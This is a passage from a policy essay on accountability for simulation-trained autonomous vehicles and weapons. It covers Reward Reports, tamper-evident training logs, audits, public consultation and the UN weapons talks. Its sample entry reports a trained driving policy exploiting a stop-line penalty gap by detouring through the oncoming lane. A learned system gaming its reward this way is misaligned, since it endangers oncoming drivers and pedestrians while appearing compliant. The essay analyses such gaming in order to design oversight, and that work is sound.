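No maker of cars or weapons appears to have adopted Reward Reports. The project's website, Reward Reports, names no adopter and says many questions remain about where the framework applies. Besides the traffic controller, the published examples cover a game-playing program, a film recommender and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with the chatbot's designers, but the finished report could not state how often Meta would retrain the chatbot or what would prompt an update. Lambert, in *Deep RL Course documentation*, writes that many of the most influential systems belong to largely unregulated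 companies, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". But the public can't document a penalty it has never seen, so outsiders could write a decent report on Gigaflow, whose developers published its weights, but almost nothing about the software in a car sold to consumers.

### A sample entry for the red-light penalty

If a company planned to sell cars with the Tartu policy, its entry on red lights could look like the one below. The penalties and test results come from the Tartu research, while the discount factor, dates and decisions are invented.

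| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the car from entering a junction on red |
| Penalty | 0 to 1 point in training, varying by car; 1 point in cars on sale |
| What triggers it | The car's body touches the stop line while the light is red |
| Known gap | The line does not cover the oncoming lane |
| Related settings | 0.25 points per waypoint; discount factor of 0.99; traffic lights off in half of all episodes |
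| People at risk | Oncoming drivers and motorcyclists; pedestrians on the crossing |
| Test results | 110 violations inspected: about 18 detours through the oncoming lane, about 92 due to a different definition of a violation |
| Alternatives | Extra penalty for driving through the junction on red; separate check outside the policy. Neither tested yet |
| Monitored outside the reward | Detours per 1,000 red lights |
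| Update triggers | Any detour on a public road; any change to the line, the penalty, the discount factor or the timing of the lights |
| Decision, 3 March | Head of safety blocks release until a retrained policy passes 3,000 red lights without a detour |
| Changelog, 10 March | Line extended across the road for cars entering the junction; retraining started |

An official who saw only the size of the penalty would conclude that the company had been as strict as its training allowed. The known gap shows otherwise, and a reader can understand it without knowing what a discount factor is. However, the company could fill in that row only because somebody had watched the recordings, and a report will omit any loophole that nobody has found.

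### Conditions for simulations that inform policy

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three preconditions for a different kind of simulation, in which language models play the members of a population so that officials can try out a policy, such as a plan for evacuating a stadium. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or simulate without accountability. These preconditions need some adapting for autonomous weapons and vehicles, because an official can disregard a simulated forecast, but a machine trained in a simulator acts on what it learned there.

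Luo and colleagues' demands about accountability apply almost unchanged to simulation-based training. They want the official record to name whoever made each consequential choice, including who selected the scenarios. They also want validation to be outside the control of whoever commissions the simulation, and affected people to have a formal way to contest its use. The case for naming people is arguably stronger for training, because a reward weight can affect thousands of cars without anyone signing off on it, whereas a minister who relies on a forecast still has to sign the resulting policy.

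Simulations of driving are easier to validate than simulations of public policy. A car maker can compare its simulated pedestrians with recordings of real ones, but nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. Weapons simulations are more like policy simulations, because the war a drone is meant for may never happen or may look quite different from the simulated one.

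Luo and colleagues want communities to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before developers build the model, since comments on a finished model come too late to change much. Road users could do this. A blind person or the parent of a toddler could quickly explain what is wrong with simulated pedestrians who never react to a car, like those in Tartu. But the paper also treats any divergence between a model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. This goes too far for driving, where cameras can measure how people cross a street and memory is often unreliable. Civilians in a future war zone can't take part, but armed forces could consult humanitarian organisations and people who have lived through earlier wars.

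The demand about marginalised groups has to become stricter. Where developers can't validate a simulation for some group, Luo and colleagues would restrict its use to other groups and state the exclusion prominently. That works for a forecast, but not for a car that may encounter wheelchair users on any public road. If the training simulator contained no wheelchair users, the maker should test the car with them before selling it.

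The paper also warns that an imperfect simulation can become the baseline for later simulations once it enters the official record, much as Gigaflow's reward weights have become a baseline in driving research.

### Logs, audits and incident reports

A log of training changes is narrower than a Reward Report and easier to enforce. For each change, it would record the old and new values, the reason, the person who approved it, and the test results before and after. It should cover the reward, the simulator, and the choice of deployment settings.

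A company could keep the log private and still prove later that it had not altered the entries. Software can compute a digest of each entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The company files the digest with the regulator and keeps the entry. After a crash, it hands over the entry, and the regulator computes the digest again and checks that it matches the one on file. Each entry should include the digest of the previous one, so that nobody can remove an entry from the middle of the log without detection. It should also include a long random string, because otherwise a competitor could guess likely weights and check each guess against the digest. This method proves that an entry has not changed since its digest was filed, but not that the entry was accurate.

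Checking whether it was true is a job for an independent auditor. Suppose a company logs 200 changes in a year and describes 10 of them falsely. An auditor who compares 30 randomly chosen entries with the saved training files finds at least one false entry with probability:

1 − (170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191) ≈ 81 per cent

An auditor who checks a random 15 per cent of log entries can catch widespread carelessness at low cost, but would miss a single false entry 85 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore also check all the changes most likely to hurt someone. The auditor could also retrain a policy under the logged settings and see whether it behaves like the one in the car, allowing for random variation between training runs. The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason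 to be lenient.

Gilbert and colleagues hope that public authorities will eventually certify the credentials of people who design such systems, as they do for civil engineers. A licensed engineer who had to sign off on the halved cyclist penalty would risk losing their licence as well as their job, and so would have better grounds for refusing a manager who wanted to meet a launch date.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. American rules already require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports would be more useful if they identified the policy version and deployment settings, so that investigators could group crashes by what the cars had learned. Near misses need a different arrangement, because companies have little reason to report them voluntarily. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation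 since the 1970s, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. A similar system for simulator-trained machines could warn every developer that its stop lines may have the same gap as the one in Tartu. It shouldn't cover serious injuries, because the public has a right to know which company was involved.

Vehicle regulators have begun to catalogue these risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group on AI has drafted a document that sorts risks by stage of development, including specification, model training, testing and use. A September 2026 draft still lists specification and training. The document is a reference for regulators and gives them no new power to see a reward function, but it could lead them to ask for one.

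### Asking road users how to share the risk

These measures leave open how much risk a cyclist should bear so that passengers arrive sooner. In a white paper, Gilbert and colleagues argue that a company with a large fleet decides this for everyone. Its cars might respond only to distances at a four-way stop and ignore a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's wave. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that "roads are being privatized" when other people have to adapt to the cars in this way, much as pedestrians gave up the streets to motorists a century ago.

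A consultation can put the question without mentioning coefficients. Suppose engineers can offer two settings for narrow streets, with these invented injury rates:

| Serious injuries per billion kilometres | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 6 | 2 |
| Cyclists and pedestrians | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

Setting B causes fewer injuries, but more of them happen to people outside the car. If an injury outside the car counts w times as much as one inside, setting A is better when:

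6 + 6w < 2 + 8w, so w > 2

Some people will choose B because they think every injury should count equally. Others will prefer A because the passengers, unlike the cyclist, chose to make the car trip and benefit from it. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles should help to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. This points towards A, but the group didn't specify how far to go. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to consult bodies representing road users about its safety principles, and it could ask them about this choice then.

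After a public consultation, an elected authority still has to decide. It could set a limit on injuries to people outside the car and let engineers choose the weights. The public also needs a way to reopen the decision if the cars don't behave as people were told they would. In the hypothetical traffic project, two cities could review and contest the controller's performance every six weeks, which is a stronger right than being able to submit complaints.

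American law might offer other ways to contest a company's choices. Gilbert and colleagues suggest treating a fleet above a certain size as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone fairly, with a third party setting or overseeing its performance targets. They also discuss tests that the scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed for applying constitutional limits to private suppliers of AI. One test is whether the supplier performs a function that traditionally belongs only to government. Running a city's traffic lights could be such a function, though driving a taxi plainly isn't.

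### Preparing for war

The people most at risk from an autonomous weapon usually live outside the country that trains it and cannot vote there. Traditional just war theory is of limited help because it covers only when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Some philosophers add principles of just preparation for war, sometimes called jus ante bellum, on how a state arms and trains its forces in peacetime. Harry van der Linden, for example, has argued for a theory of just military preparedness.

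Training choices fit this idea well. If an engineer leaves surrendering soldiers out of a simulator, that can years later restrict how a commander can lawfully use a drone trained in it, and the commander may have no time to fix the problem. A legislature also has the most influence during preparation, because it has not yet approved the money and nobody is under fire. But preparation covers almost everything an army does, so the principle can justify parliamentary interest in training choices without showing which of them deserve a vote.

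A US law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report periodically to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. A classified annex to these reports could include the same short description of each weapon's training that senior officers should see, along with the name of whoever approved the result. Members of Congress could then question that person, but few have the staff to tell whether the answers are true, so they would need help from auditors.

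### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, the participants agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules would be binding.

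The draft text of December 2025, published as CCW GGE LAWS (2026), mentions simulation, data and training, but mostly not in connection with training weapons in simulation. It calls for testing with "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use, which would provide evidence about the weapon, and the training it mentions is for commanders and operators. It also calls for measures against unintended bias, "including bias in data sets". Because data sets are only one example, these measures could also cover a biased simulator, such as one in which every military vehicle is green.

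The draft also includes a broader provision for states to ensure human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon. If the lifecycle begins with development, somebody would have to exercise judgement over training, but the provisions on testing and bias don't specify who or mention reward functions.

The expert group behind the draft adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it does not reflect all the progress made. Turkey said, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that the report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets. Other governments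 don't have to accept that reading, but Turkey alone could block a treaty that contradicted it because the forum works by consensus.

A treaty could avoid this conflict by requiring each state to keep training records and have its own inspectors check them. Foreign inspection would have limited value anyway. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could show them one reward function and retrain the weapon under another the following week.

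### Secrecy, gaming and paperwork

Military secrecy is a good reason not to publish a drone's reward function, but inspectors with security clearances could still read it in a secure room, run their own scenarios and publish a short finding without numbers. For a ground-attack drone, they might report that the simulator included surrendering soldiers and that the drone met its approved limit in their tests.

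Confidential review depends on the inspectors' independence, which the public can't easily judge. In 1983, Congress created an independent office for operational testing inside the Pentagon, which reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025. Inspectors of training would be better protected from such cuts in a body that answers to the legislature, with a right to tell a legislative committee when someone refuses them a file.

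Trade secrets require less caution, because inspectors can visit the company, and the company can use digests to prove what it did without publishing the details. Outcomes such as the average distance at which cars pass cyclists are hardly secret, because competitors can measure them with a camera.

Disclosure may also lead developers to tune a car to the published measures and neglect everything else, and lead other drivers to cut in front of a car that they know will always brake. Secret test scenes would limit the tuning, but the authority can do little about the other drivers, who would discover how the car behaves within weeks even if nobody published it. An audit should therefore include tests with drivers who exploit the car's cautious behavior.

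People have done little with voluntary Reward Reports in four years, so the worry that documentation will become paperwork without effect is justified. Documentation is most likely to change behaviour if a decision depends on it. In the sample entry, the head of safety blocks the release until the retrained policy passes a test. A regulator could similarly bar a company from installing a new policy in its cars if the entry for it is missing or false.

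Finally, lay people can't judge coefficients, as engineers may object, but they don't need to. The residents in the invented traffic project never discussed α. They complained about noise and diesel fumes, and it was the officials' job to connect the complaint to the controller. Luo and colleagues warn that a technical model can replace the judgement of legislators who don't understand it. The same could happen in a consultation if the company chose which settings to present. It could offer two that suit it and leave out a slower one that injures fewer people in both groups. An independent body should therefore choose the options and be able to order the engineers to train and test one that the company left out.
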